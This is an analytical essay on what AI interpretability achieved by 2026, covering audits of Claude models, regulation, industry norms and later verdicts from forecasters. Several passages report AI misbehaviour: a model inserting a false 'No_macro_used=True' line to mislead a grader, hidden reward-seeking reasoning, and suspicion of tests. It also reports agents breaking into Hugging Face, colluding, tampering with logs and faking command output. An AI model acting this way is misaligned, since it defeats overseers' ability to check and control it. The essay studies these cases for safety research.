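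A model that detects signs of Russian where there are none has probably learned a false rule. This inference led the researchers to check the training data, where they found the half-translated examples. It is hard to think of a question that would have led them there as directly, because a person who asks a tool "Does the model think this user is Russian?" has already guessed most of the answer.

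In the second case, automated tests of behaviour had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes disregarded a tool's output. The researchers gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own figure. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for a number ending in 91 outweighed those for one ending in 92.

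The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. Their interpretation is plausible, but the graph supports only the explanation of where the number came from. It provides little evidence about the model's intent, which an auditor would most want to know.

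### Measuring unspoken suspicion

The third finding came from the model's internals. In one safety test, a model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to do so, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but an NLA description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

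Nobody can check directly what a model believes, so the researchers tested whether their measure of suspicion gave the results they would expect. For each transcript, they took 50 random positions in the model's response and had the NLA describe the activation at each. Another AI model judged whether each description referred to a test. If any of the 50 did, they counted the transcript as suspicious. Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the AI judge 97 per cent of the time.

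They made three comparisons:

- *Tests and real use.* Suspicion appeared in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. In 50 transcripts of real programming work at Anthropic, the measure flagged two, and both were conversations about designing tests.
- *Steering.* On six tests, adding a direction for "this is a test" to the model's activations raised the measure, and subtracting the direction lowered it. This included tests of knowledge on which the model never mentioned being tested.
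- *More realistic wording.* The researchers had Claude rewrite the questions of 11 tests. A chemistry exam question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the falls were small enough to be chance.

Together these are good evidence that the measure picks up something like suspicion, but weaker evidence that the model was suspicious on any particular test. The researchers treat the two flagged programming transcripts out of 50, or 4 per cent, as an approximate level of background noise. But two cases in 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.5 to 14 per cent, so a test just above the 5 per cent line might show no real suspicion.

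The measure also misses cases. On the blackmail test, the model openly said it suspected a test in more transcripts than the measure flagged. Sampling explains part of this gap. If 1 per cent of the positions in a response reveal suspicion, a random sample of 50 positions has only about a 40 per cent chance of including one of them. But the descriptions often gave no sign of suspicion even right beside the words in which the model stated it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare tests, and not to estimate how suspicious a model is.

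Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test may be an easier way to get the same information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might work, but give two reasons to prefer the NLA. A model asked afterwards can look back over the whole conversation and put together clues it missed at the time, and a deceptive model might lie. The NLA receives only one activation at a time, so they think it is less able to make new inferences. Both reasons are sensible, but neither shows that the NLA is more accurate.

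### Claude Mythos Preview and later models

The case closest to what people originally hoped for from interpretability involves Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced in April as the company's most capable model so far. In one training transcript, the model was told to complete a task without macros, which are shortcuts that run a series of commands. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its program. The model had not written down any reasoning about a grader, but the NLA descriptions showed such reasoning and described the line as a trick to mislead the grader.

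This is a sign of deception in a model that nobody had trained to deceive. It is only one example, and a careful reader of the program could have seen without the NLA that the line was false. But the NLA indicated the motive, and without that the line might have looked like a careless mistake or a leftover from an earlier draft.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the same kind of reasoning in a simpler setting. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its system prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA descriptions did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and used the edited versions to steer the model. It gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when they steered it in a random direction. The edit didn't mention producing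 odd numbers, so the result suggests that the NLA had captured a belief that influenced the model's choice. But small changes to the prompt also changed the model's behaviour, so this may not apply to grading in general.

*Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's alignment assessment of Mythos Preview, reports white-box evidence that in about 29 per cent of the transcripts from behavioural audits, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. It describes the model's hidden reasoning about graders as occasional.

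For Claude Sonnet 5, a later and smaller model, the internal evidence mostly matched what testers could already see. Anthropic reports in its system card that the model mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest, but Anthropic considered the trend worth watching closely.

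Most of what Anthropic's researchers have first noticed in a model's internals therefore concerns how the model represents its tests. Developers can use these findings to decide which good results to distrust and which tests to rewrite, but not to predict how the model will behave when it believes the situation is real. Even a model that recognises every test could behave equally well outside them, and a model that recognises none could still have a flaw that the tests didn't cover.

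These are also case studies, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose partly to familiarise readers with the method. They show that some leads were correct, but not how many were wrong. To calculate an error rate for audits of released models, researchers would need a list of leads recorded before anyone checked them.

### Internals in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports make a general argument about how likely the company's models are to cause a catastrophe, rather than describing one model as a system card does. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic gave about one page to "exploratory interpretability investigations". Other pages covered the models' ability to commit sabotage, whether their written reasoning is faithful, and exercises with deliberately misaligned models. Anthropic separately argued that the models could do only a limited amount of reasoning without writing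 it down. Page counts are a crude measure, but together with the word "exploratory" they suggest that interpretability was one of several kinds of supporting evidence.

The company's risk estimates then rose. In a risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the overall risk to be very low but higher than for earlier models, and said it would need to make faster progress on reducing risks to keep them low. The August report introduced three kinds of catastrophic risk: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that Anthropic set out the first more formally than the other two. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent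 cybersecurity incidents as a reason.

Interpretability tools improved considerably between February and August, with natural language autoencoders in May and the Jacobian lens in July. Any reassurance they provided was not enough to keep the estimate from rising, though the models had also become more capable, so the comparison does not isolate the tools' effect. Axios attributes the increase to an event rather than to a reading of a model's activations.

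### The Hugging Face break-in

In the most serious incident of 2026, investigators had to work out what a very large number of AI agents had done and why. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The tasks came from a benchmark called ExploitGym, and its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a place to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

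Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists two main sources of evidence, both text: more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full written reasoning.

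The investigators could not query the main model, record its activations or otherwise examine its internals. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on this model, an experimental one that OpenAI never intended to release. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it and barred even its own researchers from using it. The investigators could use GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model behind most of the remaining agents, but they mainly used it to help read the transcripts.

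The text was very informative because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. They believed an automated scorer would check how they had completed their tasks, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. At least 20 per cent of them wrote about tampering with the record of their actions. They showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with access to the full transcript could have read it. METR suspects this is partly because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026) adds in his own summary of the inquiry that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In one of the worst examples the team found, an agent wrote a misleading description of a malicious software change it had made.

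This is close to what Segerie expected in a 2023 critique of interpretability, which recommended monitoring models' written reasoning. If a future model learned to keep its plans out of its reasoning, as Mythos Preview did with its false line about macros, investigators with the same kind of evidence could miss the motive.

The text was also far too long for the three investigators to read. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000. The model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. For example, it didn't make clear that the malicious software change was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model lied but couldn't rule it out, and the same model had taken part in the attack.

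The agents had also falsified some of the evidence by faking the recorded results of commands in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". METR found only small, obvious trials of the technique, but better fakes would have been harder to find.

In the LessWrong discussion of the *Brief independent investigation*, one reader asked whether interpretability would help at this scale, when even reading the transcripts was almost impossible. An NLA on its own would make the problem worse. It can write up to about 500 tokens (words or word fragments) about a single activation, so describing every position in a million-token transcript could produce 500 million more. Investigators would have to sample, and Opus 4.6's blackmail test shows how much a sample can miss. A probe is more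 practical because it produces only one number per position, but someone must already have trained it to detect the right thing. Another reader asked about using open models to read the transcripts, since researchers could study those models' internals during the reading. That would address the worry about dishonest AI investigators, but only as well as the available tools can detect dishonesty.

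OpenAI had also limited the inquiry to seven questions, which didn't include how the behaviour arose in training, how to correct it, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Interpretability might have helped with some of the omitted questions. For example, researchers could have compared an early version of the model with a later one, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. METR's inquiry differed from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' investigation of the language switching at least as much in access as in method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the model, its earlier versions and its training data, while METR had what the agents wrote.

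Better insight into the model probably wouldn't have prevented the break-in. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several earlier warnings that staff noticed, none of which led to a response strong enough to prevent it. In May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test but decided they didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software server. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weak points it knew of, but resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. The company acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of these signs.

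OpenAI's plan to prevent another incident includes stronger isolation, changes to training, and more monitoring of models' written reasoning. OpenAI also maintains that the safeguards on its public products, which were not in place during the tests, would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

### Verdicts on use in practice

- *Auditing: partly met.* Anthropic has used interpretability in its assessments of several models before release, and has learned things from it that the models' answers did not reveal. In none of these cases did a reading of a model's internals lead the company to discard the model and train another, which was Olah's original idea.
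- *Auditing for deception: partly met.* The hidden reasoning about a grader in Mythos Preview is better evidence than anything from the planted-flaw experiments, since nobody had put it there. One small example doesn't show that auditors would find deception in a model that was trying to hide it from them.
- *Force-multiplier for alignment research: met.* NLA descriptions led researchers to the faulty training data behind Opus 4.6's language switching, which is just the kind of help Nanda described. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment also told Anthropic something about its tests that it could not have learned from the scores. Neither case shows how often this happens or how much time it saves.
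- *Better understanding of failures: partly met.* Interpretability has explained some minor failures. METR's inquiry into the most serious incident of the year did without it.
- *Segerie's prediction that interpretability would explain surprises only after other methods had found them: partly met.* Behaviour came first with Sonnet 4.5 and with two of the three findings on Opus 4.6. Internals came first with Opus 4.6's unspoken suspicion and with Mythos Preview.
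- *Anthropic's roadmap goal of "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" by October 2026: met.* The Mythos Preview finding alone is enough for such a modest goal, and it came well before the deadline.
- *Amodei's goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027: not yet due.* Anthropic's published successes on released models cover only a few kinds of problem, and none of them comes with the miss rates and false-alarm rates that "reliably" requires. If the deadline were the start of 2027, the verdict would almost certainly be "not met".

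## Effects on law, industry norms and science

Interpretability can help a company's own researchers, but several of the 2022 theories depended on it changing how rivals, customers and governments behave. Nanda's discussion group ranked these theories low. The main evidence on whether interpretability has changed that behaviour is in laws, official codes and the reasons companies give for their decisions.

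### What the law requires

In 2025 Amodei did not want governments to make companies use interpretability to scan their models. He wrote that a mandate made no sense "at least at this stage", because interpretability was so undeveloped that "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He preferred a law requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability to test models before release, and had already suggested something similar to California.

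Five months later California passed a disclosure law, SB 53, whose main provisions don't mention interpretability or activations. These provisions apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each company must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, such as dangerous capabilities, outside assessments and the security of model weights. When it releases a model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. A company could comply with all of these provisions using behavioural tests alone.

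Two of the provisions could still affect how much companies look inside their models. One is the duty, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, to describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If most developers began to audit models with white-box tools, a company that didn't would be under pressure to explain why. The law would then reinforce a norm, but it does little to create one, since disclosures that match or exceed best practice are "encouraged, but not required".

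The other provision may discourage companies from looking closely at their models. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, so a company that looks less closely will have less to report. Such incidents include cases where a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". This applies only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The false line about macros from Claude Mythos Preview would hardly qualify, but a white-box tool might one day provide the first evidence of a case that does.

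The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring white-box work. It is voluntary, but following it makes it easier for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Its safety and security chapter commits companies with the most capable models to give their evaluators adequate access, which can include a model's activations where appropriate, but the evaluators don't have to use them. The suggested evaluation methods are mostly behavioural, such as benchmarks, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and studies of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks.

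The United States has no comparable federal law. States have led the regulation of AI so far (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei opposed a 2025 attempt to block state regulation and put no federal rules in its place.

Federal policy has treated interpretability as a subject for research. When the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, Bau Lab's *AI Action Plan RFI* argued that AI's greatest value would be knowledge that people don't yet have, and that they would need interpretability to obtain it. The plan, published in July 2025, recommended a research programme on interpretability, AI control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA. This supports the field but gives AI companies no reason to examine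 a model before releasing it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes something that would, recommending that federal agencies prioritise interpretable AI when they buy systems. The Action Plan's best-known condition on federal purchases of language models was that they be free of ideological bias.

Some older laws give companies a commercial reason to invest in interpretability. Amodei pointed out that lenders can't use opaque models for mortgage decisions where the law requires those decisions to be explainable. But a lender can also comply by using a simpler model. These laws protect applicants from unexplained refusals and don't address whether a model is deceptive.

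By November 2026 Amodei was asking for much stronger laws than in 2025. His outline for federal legislation has five principles, none of them about interpretability: risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and powers to slow development down. In the passages quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Amodei wants companies to assess "alignment, monitoring, and security risks" each time they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, but he does not specify a method. This is probably sensible, since a law that named today's tools would soon be out of date. It also suggests that, after 19 months of progress, he was still not ready to write an "AI MRI" into law.

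### Which developers look inside before release

Examining models' internals before release could become an industry norm without a law requiring it. Nanda hoped for such a norm, and Amodei thought it likely for the most capable models.

Anthropic appears to be the only leading developer that routinely publishes white-box results when it releases a model. It says all its recent system cards include interpretability evidence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have interpretability researchers, and OpenAI's team found the toxic persona feature, but neither company includes such findings in its release reports as routinely. Anthropic has no dated commitment to keep publishing these results, because it retired its roadmap goal in October.

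Companies have been more willing to use probes as filters against misuse. In January 2026 Google DeepMind researchers described probes that help detect misuse of Gemini, the company's main model, as it happens. Anthropic published a similar design the same month, in which a probe on the model's activations does the first check and passes suspicious conversations to a classifier that needs more compute. Probes suit this job because the model has already computed the activations, so reading them takes very little extra compute. These filters use model internals in commercial products, but they detect dangerous requests from users rather than hidden flaws in the model, so they aren't the sort of inspection that Nanda and Amodei had in mind.

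Amodei calls his theory of how norms spread a "race to the top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In 2025 he appealed to competitors more directly, warning that Anthropic would seek a commercial advantage in interpretability and that they should invest in it too if they didn't want that to happen. Interpretability has spread as a field of research, but companies are not yet widely expected to do it before a release.

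Even at Anthropic, outsiders see only the findings that the company publishes. In September, Amodei acknowledged of its risk reports and model cards that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted by Ball). His remedy is to embed outside evaluators with the kind of access that employees have. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as the first to work inside Anthropic. According to Ball, they get desks, badges and laptops, and a contract that lets them publish without Anthropic's editorial control. People with that much access could check white-box findings for themselves, which METR's investigators could not do for the main model in the Hugging Face break-in. But the case for embedding evaluators rests on independence and access, and doesn't depend on interpretability.

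### Whether rivals can inspect each other

Nanda's theory about cooperation was that rival developers might trust each other more if they could look inside each other's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, an unusual step for competitors, but they used behavioural tests and neither gave the other its weights. Sharing activations would risk revealing how a company's model works, so better interpretability tools might make rivals more reluctant to allow inspection.

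Interpretability also doesn't address the main obstacle to an agreement to slow AI development, which is the difficulty of detecting secret training runs. In June 2026 Anthropic called for the leading laboratories to consider a coordinated pause and discussed how to verify one. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," the company wrote (reported by Quartz, 2026), and whoever secretly continued could take the lead. Even with a perfect white-box tool, an inspector can examine only the models that a company or country admits to having. To find the others, inspectors would need to track chips, electricity and people. Interpretability could help later, for example to check that a declared model lacks a forbidden ability, but no agreement has reached that stage.

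### The reasons people gave for slowing down

Nanda thought that clear examples of dangers inside models might make it easier to agree on a slowdown. In 2026 many people in the industry did call for one, and they gave their reasons in writing:

- *June.* Anthropic's call for a coordinated pause came with a warning that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).
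- *July.* In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. They believed that companies could be close to automating AI research, and feared that AI's capabilities would advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".
- *September.* Amodei wrote that two things had convinced him. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

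None of these reasons is a finding about a model's internals. The first is about capability and the speed of research. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence about behaviour, and investigators established the agents' motives from what the agents wrote. In comments published with the July statement, the computer scientist Dawn Song also pointed to capability tests in which AI agents had found and exploited weaknesses in real software.

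Interpretability came up in the argument about a slowdown mainly because there was too little of it. The July signatories worried about losing the ability to understand AI, and Amodei wanted some of the extra time to go to interpretability research. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because studying that period's models to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026 he considered current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He was arguing from what researchers could learn from the models if they had time, not from what they had already found.

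In 2025, Amodei predicted that "smoking gun" evidence of AI's dangers would most likely come from interpretability. The incident that changed his mind in 2026 counts against that prediction, because its evidence was in messages, files and transcripts. The break-in can reasonably be counted as a smoking gun because it persuaded Amodei himself, although some readers may disagree because it did little damage.

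### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced several steps at once. Headlines tended to merge them, and some described a six-week delay to a release when the six weeks applied to training. Their stated reasons also differ:

| Step | Stated reason |
|---|---|
| Pausing the general release of new frontier models | The classifiers that detect misuse were not good enough for more capable models |
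| Delaying the first stage of training for the next model by at least six weeks | To secure the model's weights and improve its alignment |
| Limiting the use of one frontier model inside the company | To continue testing it and strengthen monitoring and controls |
| Waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors | A first step towards a speed limit on self-improvement |

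Amodei described the training delay as proactive. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no specific security incident or concern caused it. Anthropic paused the release, however, because of the quality of its misuse classifiers. Some of these may well read activations, like the design the company published in January. But the company was worried about what users might get past the classifiers, and Amodei did not mention any findings about the model from white-box tools.

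The delay could still benefit interpretability. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Some of them may use or build white-box tools, though interpretability is not listed by name.

The steps are also small, and Anthropic took them alone. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, reports a model in which the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. In the same model, the 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. The model of AI progress behind these figures is speculative, and Lifland thinks the first figure is a slight underestimate. ABC News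 reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The industry seriously debated slowing down in 2026 but did not coordinate a slowdown.

### A change of culture

Olah hoped interpretability would lead machine learning researchers to design models deliberately and to feel uneasy about building what they didn't understand.

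People express more unease about AI openly than they did in 2019. In 2025 the chief executive of a leading AI company called it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant" of how very powerful systems work, and a year later more than a thousand of the industry's employees signed a statement that included a similar worry. In Olah's analogy, however, a bridge-builder becomes uneasy after watching someone analyse a bridge properly. The 2026 signatories mostly wrote about how fast AI was improving, and would probably have been just as worried without interpretability research.

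Deliberate design has made less progress. METR's researchers attribute much of Anthropic's acceleration to help from AI. Faster experiments run by AI make trial and error more productive, so developers have less need to understand why one attempt worked before trying the next.

### Learning from a model's internals

In microscope AI, the last of Olah's four benefits, people would learn from a model's internals instead of building an agent. The best evidence that people can learn this way comes from chess.

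Schut and colleagues published *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* in 2023. They studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. They wanted to find ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not:

1. They took positions in which AlphaZero's search had found a best line of play and a worse one. If z⁺ is the program's activations along the better line and z⁻ its activations along the worse one, they looked for a direction v such that v·z⁺ is larger than v·z⁻ across many positions. Each such direction was a candidate concept.
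2. They tested whether a concept could be taught by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They kept the concept if the student then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind.
3. They tested whether the concept was new by comparing AlphaZero's games with human ones. They kept it if activations from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the direction better than activations from human games could.
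4. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

All four grandmasters did better on the second set of puzzles. This is impressive because grandmasters have little left to learn from ordinary teaching, but the study was very small and had no control group. If each player had an even chance of improving by luck, all four would improve about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). Practice with unusual puzzles could also have helped. The correct answer was the move AlphaZero preferred, so the players may partly have learned to guess the kind of move it plays.

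The grandmasters also had to work out each concept for themselves from well-chosen examples of AlphaZero's play, with no written explanation. Segerie had said that Go players learn from how Go programs play, without looking inside them. In the chess study, researchers used AlphaZero's internals to choose the examples, which is useful but more modest than reading knowledge directly out of a network.

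Biology offers more practical cases. In *InterPLM* (2024), Simon and Zou trained SAEs on ESM-2, a Meta model that learned to predict missing parts of protein sequences. They found up to 2,548 features in a single layer that matched known biological concepts, such as binding sites, covering up to 143 concepts. By comparison, at most 46 neurons in a layer matched known concepts, covering at most 15. These matches show that the model has learned some real biology, but the new information for biologists comes from mismatches. When a feature for a certain kind of site is active on a protein whose database entry lists no such site, the entry may be incomplete, and a biologist can check.

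In January 2026 Goodfire and Prima Mente, a company that builds AI models of biology, reported a possible new marker for Alzheimer's disease. They studied a model that looks for signs of the disease in DNA fragments from blood, and found that it relied heavily on the fragments' lengths. They then built a much simpler classifier from those lengths and reported that it performed well on a separate group of patients. This closely follows Olah's recipe, since people took an idea from a model and could use it on its own. The result is still early, and fragment lengths can also depend on how a laboratory collects and stores blood, so the marker needs testing on larger groups from many clinics before doctors could rely on it.

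Microscope AI has worked as a source of hypotheses in a few narrow fields, but it has had no visible effect as an alternative to agents. Olah mostly expected microscopes to lose commercially, and they have. Companies now sell agents as their main products and test them in groups of more than a thousand, and nobody in the 2026 debate seriously proposed replacing them with models that people only study. Even the chess study took its concepts from a system trained to act, though only within chess games.

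### Verdicts on institutions and science

- *Cooperation between actors: not met.* Rivals have tested each other's models and agreed to some outside scrutiny, but no agreement depends on anyone inspecting a model's internals.
- *Clear examples from interpretability making a slowdown easier to agree on: not met.* Capability, the automation of research and the Hugging Face break-in drove the calls for a slowdown. Anthropic acted alone in November, for other reasons.
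- *Amodei's prediction that "smoking gun" evidence would most likely come from interpretability: not met.* The evidence that persuaded Amodei himself came from behaviour and text. The prediction has no date, so a later discovery could still bear it out.
- *Norm setting: not met.* One company's habit is not yet an industry norm.
- *Amodei's prediction that scans would become a key part of testing and releasing the most capable models: partly met.* Anthropic uses white-box evidence in its assessments, though other methods still carry most of the weight.
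- *Enabling regulation: not met.* No provision examined here requires a developer to look inside a model. The EU code comes closest, by giving evaluators access to activations where appropriate.
- *Awareness of ignorance: too vague to score.* People in the industry admit more openly how little they understand, but Nanda's entry gives no way to tell how much change would count, or how much of it interpretability caused.
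- *Microscope AI: partly met.* People have learned a few things from models' internals, in chess and biology. On Olah's original reading, in which microscopes take the place of agents, the verdict would be "not met".
- *Segerie's prediction that people would not learn radically new things about the world by reading a model's internals: met.* The Alzheimer's marker is the best candidate for an exception, and even if it holds up it would be a useful clue and not a radical discovery.
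- *Segerie's prediction that interpretability would probably never do as much for coordination as the 2023 statement on AI risk: met.* The largest collective appeal of 2026 was another signed statement, and it cited no interpretability results.

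## What forecasters, critics and research teams concluded later

Many of the people who made or criticized these predictions have since said publicly how they think interpretability turned out. These opinions are most useful from people who wrote down a forecast beforehand or gave up a view that benefited them, and less useful from people who are recruiting for a new research agenda or selling a product.

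### Forecasts that someone can score

On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper published ten predictions, each with a probability, about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Casper, a researcher at MIT, had long argued that researchers should judge interpretability by whether it produces useful tools. Anthropic's paper, on Claude 3 Sonnet, came out on 21 May, and Casper graded his predictions the same day.

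By his reckoning, the paper did the three things he had considered more likely than not. It presented features that looked convincing, used them to change the model's behaviour in simple ways, and gave a proof of concept for a useful kind of task. It did none of the seven things he had considered unlikely, which included removing a harmful behaviour as well as existing methods could, finding and fixing a flaw nobody knew about, and using an SAE to flag unusual inputs.

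Casper also scored the paper against his predictions. For each item to which he had given probability p, he added 1 − p if the paper did it and subtracted p if it did not. The total was −0.74, and he concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations. Since the paper had three successes, the total equals 3 minus the sum of the ten probabilities, so he had expected 3.74 successes on average. A shortfall of less than one item could easily be luck, so the score only weakly supports his further suggestion that Anthropic's interpretability work might be better explained as "safety washing" than as practical safety research.

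The pattern in his forecasts is more informative than his score. He expected attractive demonstrations but no methods that outperformed simpler ones, and other researchers who ran comparisons in 2025 mostly found the same. He graded his own forecasts, but anyone can check most of them against the paper.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known pessimists about AI, posted a harder question on the prediction market Manifold, about whether people will have "transparency into any useful internal pattern within a Large Language Model" by the end of 2026 whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. The person who creates a Manifold market normally decides how it resolves, so the answer depends on how Yudkowsky interprets "useful" and "unfamiliar".

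Each of the obvious candidates fails one of the conditions. OpenAI's toxic persona feature is useful, but the concept of a villain was familiar well before 2006. The wave-based method of addition surprised the researchers who found it, but the network was small and trained only to add. Induction heads continue a pattern that has appeared before, and that idea isn't new. On this evidence, a strict judge would probably say no, though a generous one might accept an unfamiliar mechanism for a familiar task.

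### Nanda's change of mind

In 2022 Neel Nanda preferred auditing finished models to using interpretability in training, and thought that even a very capable deceptive model might not be able to hide its thoughts. By May 2025 he no longer expected interpretability to find deceptive AI reliably. He led Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team but was writing in a personal capacity. He said he had once believed interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards.

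The argument he abandoned is the familiar one that a deceptive model can fake its words more easily than its internal processing, so developers have to look inside. Nanda came to think that this holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. He gave six reasons:

- *Gaps in the tools.* SAEs and similar methods have errors, and researchers can misread the features they do find.
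- *No answer key.* Nobody knows what is really going on in a model, so researchers have to measure progress by stand-ins of varying quality.
- *The long tail.* Alongside some clean structure, models seem to have a great mass of special cases and half-learned rules. Nanda guessed that deception would be in the clean part but couldn't be sure.
- *Proving a negative.* Someone who has found no circuit for deception may simply have missed it, and it is unclear whether understanding 99 per cent of a model would be enough.
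- *Scale.* Most of the best results came from toy models or older language models, and automating the work would add another source of error.
- *Concealment.* A capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them.

He defined "highly reliable" as roughly a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He was not very confident that interpretability could never reach this, partly because he felt he could not predict what huge numbers of AI researchers might discover. He was also pessimistic about every other way of making superintelligent AI reliably safe.

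Nanda proposed instead using interpretability as one of several imperfect layers. If behavioural tests miss 20 per cent of dangerous models, a probe misses half, and their misses are independent, only 10 per cent of dangerous models get past both. The probe adds nothing if it misses every model that the tests miss. Ten independent layers that each catch half would miss about one in a thousand (0.5¹⁰), which is close to his standard of reliability. But a model trying to deceive people would probably try to evade all the layers at once, so their misses would not be independent.

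Nanda's testimony is fairly strong because he helped found the field and had recruited many people to it. He also made the argument before he had the example he later used most to illustrate it. In May 2025, having just lowered his expectations of interpretability, he asked whether developers could steer a model into believing it wasn't being tested. By September Anthropic had done this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so he had guessed well about where interpretability would be useful.

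Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda at length for a podcast, summarized Nanda's view as being that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability "is probably dead". The wording is Wiblin's, and Nanda concluded that interpretability was still worth investing in as a tool that would often help but would not give high confidence.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind made this its strategy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it considers critical to making advanced AI go well. The team would choose problems that suit its skills and measure its progress on proxy tasks, which can be done on current models and resemble what researchers will eventually need to do. It also called on other researchers to do the same.

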